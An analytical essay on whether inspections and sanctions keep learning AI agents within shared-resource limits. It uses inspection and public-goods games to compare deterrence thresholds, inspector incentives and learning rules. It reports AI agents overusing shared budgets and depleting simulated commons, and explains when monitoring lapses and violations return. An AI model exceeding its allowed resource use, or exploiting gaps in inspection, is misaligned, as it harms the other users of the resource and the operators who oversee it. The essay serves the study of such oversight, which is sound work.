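# Whether monitoring and sanctions sustain cooperation among learning AI agents

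## Inspections, sanctions and two ways of adapting

AI agents are software systems that choose and carry out actions with little human direction. Organisations increasingly run many agents that share budgets, servers and data, with limits on how much each may use. An agent that exceeds its limit while the others keep to theirs usually gets more done than they do. People have long handled this problem among themselves by checking up on each other and penalising whoever they catch, and economists and evolutionary biologists have developed a large body of theory on when that works. Much of it assumes that individuals reason out their best option or copy whoever is doing well. AI agents often do neither, so it is unclear how much of the theory applies to them.

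*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, gives an example. An organisation provides a team of agents with a daily pool of API credits, which pay for calls to a software service. Each agent finishes its own task sooner by calling the service freely, and none has a reason to hold back. The pool runs out well before the reset, and every agent's work stalls, even if that agent used the service sparingly. Software companies already worry about something similar. When GitLab (2026) announced spending caps for its AI coding platform, it warned that a few heavy users could use up a team's credits before the end of the month.

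There is some evidence that agents behave this way. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of language model agents harvest a resource that regrows, such as a fishery. Reid and colleagues report that agents given neutral instructions usually ran the resource down quickly, although a sustainable strategy was open to them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also summarizes GovSim as showing that most groups fail.

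A hard cap works for the credit pool if software can meter every call and only the total matters. But if the rule is "make no call your task does not need", somebody has to read an agent's logs to tell necessary calls from wasteful ones. This takes time, so the organisation reads only some of the logs and docks the budget of any agent it finds overusing the service. Whether this keeps the agents within the rule depends on how often the organisation checks and how much it docks. It may also depend on who checks and how the agents learn.

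### The two games

The standard model of such a scheme is the inspection game, in which one side may break a rule and the other may pay to check. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) presents it with citizens and law enforcers, but the payoffs don't depend on those roles. An agent that violates the rule gains g, but loses a sanction F if an inspector checks it. The inspector pays a cost k for every check and receives a catch reward r for every violator it catches. An agent that complies earns nothing extra, and an inspector that stays idle earns nothing.

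The tables use g = 4, F = 10, k = 1 and r = 5, values that Ishikawa and Fontanari also use for one of their trajectories.

| Agent's payoff | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | g − F = −6 | g = 4 |
| Comply | 0 | 0 |

| Inspector's payoff | Agent violates | Agent complies |
|---|---|---|
| Check | r − k = 4 | −k = −1 |
| Do not check | 0 | 0 |

The sanction exceeds the gain from a violation, so a violator that meets an inspector ends up worse off than a complier. The reward for catching a violator exceeds the cost of a check, since otherwise inspectors would have no reason to check.

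Let q be the inspection probability, the chance that an inspector checks a given action. Violating then pays g − F with probability q and g with probability 1 − q, which averages out to

g − qF.

The expected sanction is qF. At q = 0.2 it is 2, so violating yields 4 − 2 = 2 on average. At q = 0.6 it is 6, so violating yields 4 − 6 = −2 on average. Complying yields 0 in both cases, so an agent that knew these averages and cared only about its own payoff would violate at q = 0.2 and comply at q = 0.6. But an agent that learns from experience sees only the outcomes of individual violations, each of which yields either 4 or −6. At q = 0.2, it gets 4 in four cases out of five on average, and −6 in the fifth.

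The inspection game leaves out the harm that violators do to each other. The public goods game puts it in. Each of n agents contributes some amount to a common pool, the pool grows by a multiplier m, and all n agents share the result equally whether or not they contributed. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the payoff of agent i as

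Πᵢ = (m/n) Σⱼ aⱼ − aᵢ,

where aᵢ, between 0 and 1, is what agent i puts in and the sum runs over everyone's contributions. Take five agents and a multiplier of 3. If all contribute 1, each ends up with 2. If one of them withholds, it gets 2.4 while the other four drop to 1.4, and if everyone withholds, everyone gets 0. Each unit an agent contributes costs it 1 and returns only m/n = 0.6 to it, whatever the others do. Withholding is therefore the violation here, and its gain is 1 − m/n, or 0.4. The temptation exists whenever m is smaller than n, and the group loses by giving in to it whenever m is larger than 1.

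Sanctions in the public goods game can be peer sanctions, where group members give up some of their own payoff to penalise one another, or institutional sanctions, where a central body penalises members under a rule. The inspection game is closer to the institutional kind because it has a separate inspector.

### Imitation

Evolutionary game theory mostly assumes that agents adapt by imitation. Fontanari (2024) describes a simple version in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*. Two agents are chosen at random, one as the learner and the other as the model, and the learner compares their payoffs, each from that agent's own last encounter. If the model did no better, the learner keeps its strategy. If the model did better, the learner copies the model's strategy with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by the largest difference the two strategies can produce.

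In the example that largest difference is 6, the distance between a sanctioned violator and a complier. Only two kinds of pairing change anything:

- A complier (payoff 0) compares itself with a violator that escaped inspection (payoff 4). It switches to violating with probability 4/6.
- A violator that an inspector caught (payoff −6) compares itself with a complier (payoff 0). It switches to complying with probability 6/6, that is, always.

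Now let x be the share of violators in the population. The pairing that produces a new violator comes up with probability (1 − x) · x(1 − q), and the pairing that produces a new complier with probability xq · (1 − x). Multiply each by its switching probability, subtract, and the expected change in x is proportional to x(1 − x)[(1 − q)g − q(F − g)]. The square bracket simplifies to g − qF. In a very large population the luck of individual pairings averages out, the constant 1/6 only sets the speed of the clock, and what remains is the replicator equation:

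dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − qF).

The right-hand factor is the average advantage of violating over complying. The factor x(1 − x) is there because agents switch by copying someone who behaves differently. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone does the same thing. When half the agents violate, x changes at a rate of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 if q = 0.2 and −0.5 if q = 0.6.

Fontanari proves the result for two-strategy games in general, but the proof requires the copying probability to rise linearly with the payoff difference. A popular alternative, the Fermi rule, uses an S-shaped curve and leads to a different equation, so assuming that agents imitate success is not enough to determine the model.

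Imitation also requires agents to see what their peers earned. Trained AI agents usually cannot, or have no way to use that information. The closest real counterpart is probably imitation among the people who deploy agents. An operator who notices that a rival's agent gets more done can switch to the rival's configuration.

### Learning from one's own rewards

Reinforcement learning trains AI agents by trial and error, usually on each agent's own rewards. In policy gradient methods, a large family of these techniques, the agent's parameters determine how likely it is to take each action, and training nudges them in the direction that raises the expected reward.

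An agent with one parameter θ is enough to show the mechanism. Its probability of violating is the sigmoid of θ, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

The letter x now stands for one agent's probability of violating and no longer for a share of a population. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes the equivalence between the two, which lets the same symbol serve for both: an inspector who samples actions at random finds violations equally often in a population where 30% always violate and in one where every agent violates 30% of the time. The agent's expected payoff is x(g − qF), and differentiating it with respect to θ gives the update

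θ ← θ + α x(1 − x)(g − qF),

where α, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of each step.

A real agent does not know q and cannot compute this average. Instead, it acts, receives a payoff R, and changes θ by αR(1 − x) if it violated or by −αRx if it complied. On average, this changes θ by the same amount. Suppose α = 0.1 and the agent starts at θ = 0, so x = 0.5. If it violates and is not inspected, its payoff is 4, so θ rises by 0.2 and x rises to about 0.55. If it violates and is sanctioned, its payoff is −6, so θ falls by 0.3 and x falls to about 0.43. If it complies, its payoff is 0 and θ does not change. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) uses the same sampled update but gives each action its own parameter, which doubles the speed at which the agent's probabilities change.

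A Q-learning agent instead keeps a running estimate, the Q-value, of how much each action is worth, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In the version that Zheng and colleagues describe, it picks at random with a small probability ε, so it keeps trying actions it currently rates lower. After each action, it replaces the old estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and the payoff it just received: new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff. The full method keeps separate estimates for each situation the agent can perceive, and adds to the payoff a discounted estimate of what the best next action will bring. In the inspection game with α = 0.1 and both estimates at 0, one unchecked violation raises the estimate for violating to 0.4, and a sanctioned violation after that drops it to −0.24. The agent then complies until it violates again by random choice. If that violation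 goes unchecked, the estimate rises to about 0.18 and the agent returns to violating. After the same first two violations, a policy gradient agent would be only slightly less likely to violate than at the start.

### Agents that adapt only through the prompt

Policy gradient changes a model's weights, the numbers inside it. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues at DeepMind studied agents of this kind that shared a resource, each learning independently by trial and error. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains a language model's weights in the same way on two-player social dilemmas, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

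Many language model agents at work today, though, keep the same weights from one task to the next. Their behaviour can still change because it also depends on the context, meaning all the text in front of the model when it acts. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared changing the context with changing the weights on 109 software, database and simulated laboratory tasks. Putting records of earlier attempts into the context raised a small model's average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% without changing its weights. Also updating the weights with GRPO, a policy gradient method, raised it to 51.6%. So adaptation through the context can be large, but none of these tasks involved a conflict of interest between agents.

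Malenfant (2026) tested such a conflict in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. An agent could give up a private reward and pay a fee for information that protected its partner from a bad choice. In small runs of 45 episodes per fee, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, paid a fee of 0.15 about 99% of the time and a fee of 0.40 about 4% of the time. The model received no training in between, and only the payoffs described in the prompt changed. Neither the replicator equation nor the policy gradient update describes this change in behavior.

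During training, a sanction lowers the reward that drives the weight update, so it can change the agent's behaviour even if no text mentions inspections. If the agent's weights are frozen, a sanction affects it only after someone or something writes the sanction into the context, and only while that text stays there.

### Fixed and adaptive inspectors

So far q has been a constant. This is right for a fixed inspector, whose inspection probability does not depend on what the agents do. An example is a script that pulls one log in five at random, however many violations it finds.

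An adaptive inspector adjusts how often it inspects according to its own payoff. When a share x of agents violate, a check gives it an average payoff of rx − k. In the example this is 5x − 1, which is 1.5 when half the agents violate and −0.5 when a tenth of them do. A human security team that has to justify its budget is an adaptive inspector, and so is an AI system that learns when to inspect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system of this kind. One language model solves programming problems, a second decides whether to flag the answer for a closer check, and training updates the weights of both. The auditing model gains reward for catching a bad answer and loses reward for audits and false alarms, so the pressure on the solver changes as the auditor learns.

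There are three competing views on whether inspections and sanctions keep AI agents cooperative. The first, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on the economics of crime, is that agents will comply as long as the expected sanction qF exceeds the gain g. The second is that the inspector's incentives determine the outcome. An inspector that benefits only from catching violations inspects less as violations become rare, so the average violation rate depends on k and r and not on the size of the sanction. The third is that the learning rule itself changes the outcome. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes and colleagues, 2019) argued that policy gradient and the replicator equation are different updates that can behave differently on the same payoffs.

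## The view that a large enough expected sanction suffices

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker described offenders as ordinary people who weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the penalty. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to taxes in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). Their taxpayer chooses how much income to declare and saves the tax on the rest, but pays a penalty on the hidden income if the tax office audits the return. Hiding income raises the expected payoff only if the audit probability times the penalty rate is lower than the tax rate. If the tax rate is 30% and the office audits one return in ten, any penalty above three times the hidden amount makes full declaration the better choice.

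In the inspection game, the same condition for compliance is qF > g. Allingham and Sandmo also assumed that taxpayers are risk-averse, which strengthens the case. When qF equals g, violating and complying have the same expected payoff, but only violating is risky, so a risk-averse agent already complies.

### Why the learning rule seems not to matter

A fixed inspector keeps q constant, so a violation is worth g − qF on average however the other agents behave. The replicator equation and the policy gradient update both multiply this payoff by a positive factor, so if qF exceeds g, both reduce violations until hardly any are left. With g = 4, F = 10 and q = 0.6, the share of violators under the replicator equation falls from 50% to 12% after one unit of time and to 2% after two. A policy gradient agent moves in the same direction at a different speed, and a Q-learning agent's estimate for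 violating fluctuates around −2, the average payoff. By this reasoning, an operator needs to know what the agents gain by violating but not how they learn.

The public goods game has a threshold of the same form. Withholding one unit gains 1 − m/n, so contributing c units is strictly better than withholding them if

qF > c(1 − m/n).

In a group of four agents with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, each agent ends up with 32 tokens if all contribute everything. An agent that withholds everything while the others contribute ends up with 44, a gain of 12. At q = 0.3, the sanction must therefore exceed 12/0.3 = 40 tokens.

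A sanction of 41 tokens would work here if the operator can collect it. A lone withholder has 44 tokens, enough to pay. But if all four agents withhold, each has only its original 20. If the operator can take no more than that, the expected sanction is 6, while withholding still gains 12. The same scheme would then keep a compliant group compliant but fail to reform a group of violators. Carrying the unpaid debt into later rounds would solve this, as long as the agent is still around to pay it.

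### Inspectors that make mistakes

So far every inspection has revealed the truth. Suppose instead that an inspector who checks a violation recognises it with probability d, the detection rate, and that an inspector who checks a compliant action wrongly reports a violation with probability a, the false-alarm rate. A violator now expects g − qdF, and a complier expects −qaF. Compliance is strictly better when

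q(d − a)F > g.

With d = 0.8 and a = 0.1, the group of four needs a sanction above 12/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 57 tokens instead of 40. Missed violations and false alarms weaken deterrence equally, because agents have less reason to comply if they risk the sanction even when they do. If a equals d, no sanction is large enough to deter violations.

Agents that keep to the rule also lose tokens to false alarms. At the threshold, each loses g·a/(d − a) per round on average, or 1.7 tokens in this case. This loss does not depend on the inspection probability, because an operator who inspects less has to raise the sanction to compensate. If the false-alarm rate rises to 0.4, the average loss reaches 12 tokens, as much as a violator gains by withholding everything.

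### What it costs to reach cooperation

Knowing that a sanction deters does not tell an institution whether to pay for it. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, study this in a population of N agents that imitate each other by the Fermi rule. An institution pays either to punish every violator or to reward every complier, and agents occasionally change strategy at random. For the population to cooperate a share ω of the time in the long run, the sanction s on each violator has to satisfy

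s ≥ g + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / (β(N − 1)),

where β, the selection intensity, measures how strongly payoff differences influence copying. This is the deterrence threshold plus a margin for chance. In a population of 100 that plays the four-agent game above, g is 12.24 (slightly more than 12, because a violator has one more complier among its potential partners than a complier does). With β = 0.1, 99% cooperation requires a sanction of about 12.7. With β = 0.001 the agents barely respond to payoffs, and the required sanction is about 59. So the simple threshold is a good guide only if agents follow payoffs fairly closely.

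A higher sanction produces more cooperation but not necessarily more welfare, which Nguyen and colleagues define as the total payoff of all agents minus the institution's spending. A reward that costs the institution 1 and gives a complier 1 leaves this total unchanged. A punishment lowers it by both the institution's spending and the violator's loss. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the punishment that maximises welfare is either zero or, under strong selection, close to the deterrence threshold. In their simulations it was often zero. To get a positive optimum, they used a game in which the recipient of cooperation gained 25 times what the giver lost. They also show that rewards produce more welfare than equally efficient punishments in a population of 100, unless each unit of spending changes an agent's payoff by less than about 0.09.

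Their welfare measure probably undervalues punishment, though, because it adds up payoffs and spending only while the population contains both violators and compliers. It leaves out the long periods in which everyone complies, which are most of what an institution is meant to achieve. During those periods, a punishing institution has nobody to punish, while a rewarding institution has to pay everyone.

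In Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, firms can sign a commitment to adopt different technologies, and an institution spends a fixed budget on rewarding those that honour it or punishing those that break it. Coordination rose with the budget in both cases, but again rose more under rewards. Firms can avoid the punishment by never signing, an option that the inspection game does not offer.

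### Sanctions that rise with the record

The sanction can increase with repeated defections. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures, listed graduated sanctions among the features of arrangements that last. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies such a rule to the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in years of jail. Two cooperators serve 1 year each and two defectors serve 2. A defector whose partner cooperates goes free while the partner serves 3. Defecting therefore saves one year, whatever the partner does. The rule adds λk years to a defector's sentence, where k counts its earlier defections and λ sets the severity. Once λk exceeds 1, defecting adds more jail time than it saves. With λ = 0.4, an agent that looks only at the current round gains from its first three defections and loses from the fourth.

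Harré's rule catches every defection. With occasional inspections, the record grows only when an inspector catches the agent, so deterrence takes longer. In the earlier inspection game with g = 4 and q = 0.2, a constant sanction would have to exceed 20. A sanction that starts at zero and rises by 5 with each catch first exceeds 20 after five catches. At one inspection in five, that takes 25 violations on average.

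Harré expects AI systems that optimise over future rounds to hold back earlier, because they take into account that violating now makes later penalties heavier. This is plausible for an agent that can observe its own record and gives later rewards a lot of weight. A policy gradient agent trained on the payoff of single actions would do neither. False alarms also add to the record. With q = 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a fully compliant agent collects a mark about every 33 actions, so the record has to fade over time. Harré suggests this fading as a way to forgive occasional lapses.

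### Gradient learners under an imposed punishment

*LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests punishment on 40,000 agents arranged on a grid. Each agent plays the public goods game in five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. It contributes either 1 unit to every group or nothing to any of them. The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far a single update can shift the action probabilities. Their observations include how many of their neighbours comply.

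A violator loses p for each complying neighbour, so at the standard setting of p = 0.5 it loses between 0 and 2 per round. Every violator is punished in every round, which is equivalent to q = 1, and the neighbours lose nothing by punishing.

In this game, an agent that withholds from five groups gains 5(1 − m/5), or 5 − m. Compliance is better in the current round if p times the number of complying neighbours exceeds this gain, the deterrence threshold. The table compares this threshold with the multiplier at which Yang and colleagues saw cooperation become established.

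| Punishment p | Compliance pays above this m, two neighbours comply | Compliance pays above this m, all four comply | Cooperation took hold at m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

Stronger punishment made cooperation possible at lower multipliers, as the deterrence view predicts. Without punishment, the observed threshold matched the calculated one. In 50 trials per setting at p = 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the average share of compliers was 12–36% at a multiplier of 4.1, 44–72% at 4.2, and 87–100% at 4.3.

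The observed thresholds are much closer to the column for two complying neighbours than to the column for four, as one would expect of populations that start about half compliant. At p = 0.5 and a multiplier of 4.0, agents in a fully compliant population would have good reason to stay compliant, since a lone violator gains 1 and loses 2. But populations that started half compliant ended in universal violation within about 100 iterations. Under this rule, a violator's sanction shrinks as its neighbours start violating and falls to zero when they all do. A designer therefore has to check the threshold in the state where the agents start, unless the sanction is the same in every state.

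Yang and colleagues also started some populations with violators only. At a multiplier of 4.5, everyone complied within 30 iterations. This probably doesn't show recovery from the worst case, because untrained PPO agents choose almost at random, so the population would have been close to half compliant after the first step. Starting with agents that have already learned to violate would be a harder test.

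In a direct comparison at a multiplier of 4.3, punished agents reached full compliance after about 20 iterations, while unpunished agents of the same design were all violating by iteration 100. Imitating agents ended near 68% compliance and Q-learning agents near 45%. Yang and colleagues do not say whether these two groups were punished, so the results don't show how different learners respond to the same sanction.

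Two of Yang and colleagues' results fit the deterrence view badly. At p = 1.1, full cooperation appeared at a multiplier of 3.0, vanished at 3.1 and returned at higher values, although a higher multiplier makes violating less attractive. They attribute the loss of cooperation to excessive punishment, which they say trapped the agents in poor strategies, but it may also be due to chance. In the other result, a large entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their action probabilities spread out, let cooperation survive at a multiplier of 4.5 without punishment, about the same shift as p = 0.3 achieved. The bonus does not change the game's payoffs, so g − qF cannot explain its effect.

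### When the incentive stops

The models give little reason to expect that a period of heavy inspection will instill habits of compliance that last after inspections stop. When inspections end, q drops to zero and the advantage of violating rises from g − qF to g. Under the replicator equation, the share of violators then grows from any starting point above zero. Past sanctions affect this growth only through the current value of x. A population with no violators would stay compliant under pure imitation, since there would be no violator to copy, but a single agent experimenting with a violation would end that.

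Policy gradient agents should also return to violating, but they can take a long time. The update is proportional to x(1 − x), which is tiny when an agent almost never violates. With g = 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, an agent trained down to a 1% probability of violating needs about 270 average updates to get back to 50%. From 0.1%, it needs about 2,500. Slow relapse could therefore look like lasting cooperation in an experiment that ends a few hundred updates after the last inspection.

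*Data sharing games* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2021) simulates the withdrawal of a reward rather than a sanction. Two policy gradient agents, a citizen and a company that uses her data, play a prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 iterations. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Neither agent remembers earlier rounds, so neither can retaliate. For the first 500 iterations, a regulator pays each agent a bonus whenever both cooperate. Throughout the run, it also taxes their earnings and splits the revenue equally between them.

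When Gallego and colleagues combined a tax with a temporary bonus, the agents kept cooperating after the bonus stopped. Without the tax, the agents failed to sustain cooperation even when the temporary bonus was high.

The tax explains much of this. At a tax rate t, a lone defector keeps 6 − 3t and its partner receives 3t, so an agent gains 1 − 3t by defecting, whatever its partner does. The gain is 1 without a tax, 0.25 at a rate of 25%, and negative above one third. The regulator could set rates up to 50%. So after the bonus ended, the tax still removed most or all of the gain from defecting.

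The runs with a tax and no bonus fit this reading. Average payoffs settled around 3, which is also what two agents choosing at random would earn. A tax of about one third would produce that result because it leaves agents with almost no reason to shift toward either cooperation or violation. They would stay near random choice if they started there, and near cooperation if a bonus had first led them to cooperate. A temporary incentive could then have a lasting effect, but only while a permanent one keeps the gain from violation close to zero.

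For inspections, this means that q must stay where the operator set it even after violations have nearly disappeared. The deterrence view assumes that it will. Yang and colleagues could assume this because their punishment was written into the reward function, so it applied automatically and at no cost throughout training. An inspector who reads logs pays k for every check. At q = 0.6 and k = 1, inspecting a fully compliant population costs 0.6 per action and finds no violations. Someone has to keep paying for these inspections, and an inspector rewarded for catching violators has no reason to do so.

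## The view that the inspector's incentives decide the outcome

An inspector whose reward comes from catching violations will check less once the agents comply, and violating will then become worthwhile again. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, based his criticism of Becker on this feedback. It rains just as often whether or not people go out, so a walker without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given. But the police patrol more when drivers speed, so the chance of meeting them is not fixed for a driver thinking of speeding. Tsebelis called confusing the two cases the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who finds a footprint and realises that he is not alone on his island.

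### Why the sanction drops out

In the inspection game, no combination of fixed choices lasts. If every agent violates, the inspectors do best by checking everything. The agents then do better by complying, which leaves the inspectors with nothing to catch. Once the inspectors stop checking, the agents do better by violating again. At least one side has a reason to change unless both are indifferent between their two actions.

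A check earns rx − k on average, so an inspector is indifferent when

x = k/r,

which is 1/5 = 0.2 in the example. A violation earns g − qF on average, so an agent is indifferent when

q = g/F,

which is 4/10 = 0.4. This is the game's only equilibrium. Game theorists call it mixed because each side mixes its two actions: agents violate one time in five, and inspectors check two actions in five.

The formula for x does not include the sanction F. Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, as the table shows for some changes to the example.

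| Change to the example | Violation rate x | Inspection probability q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% |
| Sanction doubles to 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Compliers receive a bonus of 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Inspection cost halves to 0.5 | 10% | 40% |
| Catch reward doubles to 10 | 10% | 40% |

Tsebelis accepts that a larger sanction reduces violations at first. But inspectors then catch fewer violations and cut back on inspections, until violating is as attractive as it was before. The same happens if the institution pays agents to comply. Tsebelis still expects managers to raise penalties because doing so saves money. In the example, inspection spending falls from 0.4 to 0.2 per action. To get fewer violations, managers have to change what the inspector pays or earns. For AI agents, the inspection cost, k, may be easier to change. If software that reads logs reduced k to 0.05, the equilibrium violation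 rate would be 1%.

The size of the sanction still affects the violation rate in two cases. If the sanction is smaller than the gain from violating, agents violate even under constant inspection. It also matters when the inspector is short of staff. An inspector who can check only 30% of actions cannot reach the 40% needed to deter violations when the sanction is 10, so everyone violates. Once the sanction exceeds 4/0.3, or about 13.3, checking 30% is enough and the violation rate drops to 20%. Raising the sanction further changes only how much time the staff spend on checks.

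Tsebelis argues that this equilibrium matters even if nobody calculates it, because it also emerges when each side is uncertain about the other's payoffs, or when both sides switch to whatever has been giving them higher payoffs. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reported the same result for a model with uncertainty on both sides and for another with more than two strategies. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, thought that many commentaries had failed to overturn his criticism of treating the police like the weather, as something that doesn't respond to what others do. The claim about switching to higher payoffs is the one that matters for learning agents, and it is only partly right.

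### Cycles around the equilibrium

Suppose that inspectors, like agents, copy more successful peers, and let q be the share of inspectors who check. If the two groups are equally large, the replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − qF)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(rx − k).

At the mixed equilibrium, 20% of agents violate and 40% of inspectors check, and neither share changes. A population that starts elsewhere never reaches this point. Checking spreads when more than 20% of agents violate, and violation declines when more than 40% of inspectors check. By the time violation has fallen to 20%, far more than 40% of inspectors are checking, so it keeps falling. Checking then declines, and it falls well below 40% before violation climbs back to 20%. If half the agents violate and half the inspectors check at the start, the share of agents who violate swings between 3% and 53%, and the share of inspectors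 who check swings between 19% and 64%.

Ishikawa and Fontanari show that each lap repeats the last one exactly. The reason is that one quantity stays constant along the path. For groups of equal size it is

H = q^g · (1 − q)^(F − g) · x^k · (1 − x)^(r − k).

H is highest at the mixed equilibrium and falls to zero wherever all agents or all inspectors do the same thing. H stays constant as the population changes, so the population circles the equilibrium without reaching it or the edge where violation disappears.

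The averages over a full lap still equal the equilibrium values. In the second equation, the odds q/(1 − q) grow at the rate rx − k. The odds return to their starting value after each lap, so rx − k averages zero and x averages k/r. The same argument gives an average inspection probability of g/F. An operator who measured violations over many laps would therefore find Tsebelis's 20% violation rate, whatever the sanction.

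The sanction changes the size of the swings. If it rises from 10 to 100 and the population again starts half and half, the violation rate still averages 20%, but it peaks at almost 100% and then drops below one in a trillion. No real population has a trillion members, so the equations are not a good description at such low rates.

### When the last violator disappears

Ishikawa and Fontanari therefore simulated a finite population of 1,000 agents and 100 inspectors. In each step, two randomly chosen pairs, each made up of an agent and an inspector, play one round. The first agent may then copy the second agent, and the first inspector the second inspector, by the imitation rule described earlier, except that the rule now divides payoff differences by the largest gain that anyone in either group can make by switching. In the example that gain is 6, so an inspector that has wasted a check copies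 one that did not check with probability 1/6.

Under pure imitation, violation cannot return once the last violator has switched to complying, because no violator is left to copy. Population biologists call this kind of permanent takeover by one strategy fixation. Chance eventually brings every run to fixation, so each run ends with all agents behaving alike and all inspectors behaving alike.

Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, with k = 1 and r = 4, starting with half the agents violating and half the inspectors checking. Violation almost always died out under very large sanctions, and it also died out when the sanction was barely above the gain. Violators were most likely to take over at intermediate sanctions. The absolute size of the sanction mattered, not just its size relative to the gain. With a sanction of 10, violation often survived even when the gain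 was a small fraction of that.

The conserved quantity explains most of this. When there are fewer inspectors than agents, the inspectors' composition changes faster, and the factors of H that contain q are raised to the power of the number of inspectors per agent, here 0.1. The table uses this to show how small each group would get on the first lap without chance events, for a gain of 4. Its columns follow the order in which the low points occur.

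| Sanction F | Idle inspectors, fewest of 100 | Violators, fewest of 1,000 | Active inspectors, fewest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 71 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | 78 | 5 |
| 100 | 47 | 0.3 | below 0.01 |

With a sanction of 5, the idle inspectors disappear first. Every remaining inspector then checks all the time, violating yields 4 − 5 = −1, and violation slowly dies out. With a sanction of 100, the violators disappear first. With a sanction of 10, all groups can survive the first cycle, but the active inspectors come closest to extinction. If chance removes the last of them, every agent ends up violating.

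The benefit of very large sanctions depends on a detail of the copying rule. Both groups divide payoff differences by the same number, which is 96 when the sanction is 100. A sanctioned violator then switches with certainty, but an idle inspector copies a colleague who has just made a catch only 3 times in 96. A large sanction on agents therefore makes inspectors slow to react to the fall in violations. If each group instead divided by the largest gain within that group, a sanction of 100 would reduce the number of violators to about 65 at its lowest, and the active inspectors would disappear soon afterwards. The result would probably reverse, with violation taking over. These simulations therefore give an operator little reason to expect very large sanctions to work without evidence that its inspectors adapt slowly.

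When inspectors are very rare compared with agents, the sanction again stops mattering, and the outcome depends on the starting violation rate. If that rate is below k/r, which is 25% in these simulations, idle inspectors do better than active ones, so the few inspectors soon all become idle and the agents learn that violations go unpunished. If it is above 25%, the inspectors all become active and violation dies out. A population that starts out mostly honest therefore ends up worse off than one that starts out full of violators. Ishikawa and Fontanari saw this in their simulations, though with only two inspectors, chance made the pattern less clear. With more inspectors per agent, the starting rate made almost no difference, and violation died out more often.

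All of these endings assume that lost strategies never come back. In practice, agents sometimes experiment, and a manager can order an idle team to resume its checks. Either would make the endings long but temporary.

### One inspector that reacts at once

Many organisations have a single security team rather than a population of inspectors who copy one another. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) models this case. Agents still imitate each other, but one inspector observes the current violation rate and immediately sets the inspection probability that is best for itself. Each additional check costs more than the last, as it would for a team with limited staff.

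The cycles disappear because the inspector responds without delay, checking more when more agents violate. When the violation rate is above its equilibrium, the inspector is already checking enough to make violating unprofitable, so the rate falls; when it is below, the rate rises. Kolokoltsov and colleagues prove that the population settles at a single mixed state in which some agents violate and the inspector checks some of the time.

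A rising inspection cost also makes the violation rate depend on the sanction again. Suppose the inspector in the earlier example pays 1.25q² to check a share q of actions, instead of a constant cost per check. Its best response is then q = 2x, where x is the violation rate. With a sanction of 10, agents are indifferent at q = 0.4, so the violation rate is again 20%. Doubling the sanction lowers the required inspection probability to 0.2, as before. But an additional check costs less at this lower inspection rate, so a violation rate of 10% is enough to make it worthwhile. The claim that sanctions have no effect on violations therefore depends on a constant cost per check. The model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues adds a second channel, because the inspector keeps the fines and so has more reason to check when they are larger. This fits Tsebelis's advice to change the inspector's payoffs.

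Kolokoltsov and colleagues also considered agents who feel uncomfortable about violating when few others do. Two different violation rates can then be stable under the same fine. As the fine falls gradually, violation rises only slightly at first, then jumps. Restoring the fine does not bring violation back to its earlier rate. Agents trained only on payoffs would lack this discomfort unless a designer wrote it into their reward.

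An inspector that reacts to the current violation rate ignores the effect of its checks on later behaviour. Tsebelis claims that the mixed equilibrium holds even if the police choose their inspection probability first and the public only responds, since police who found nobody speeding would patrol less. This assumes that the police cannot commit to a rate. Suppose an organisation loses 3 from each violation, apart from the inspector's rewards and costs. At the mixed equilibrium with g = 4, F = 10, k = 1 and r = 5, the inspector breaks even and the organisation loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per action. If the organisation instead commits to checking 41% of actions, it becomes a fixed inspector whose rate is above the deterrence threshold, so agents comply and it spends 0.41 per action on checks.

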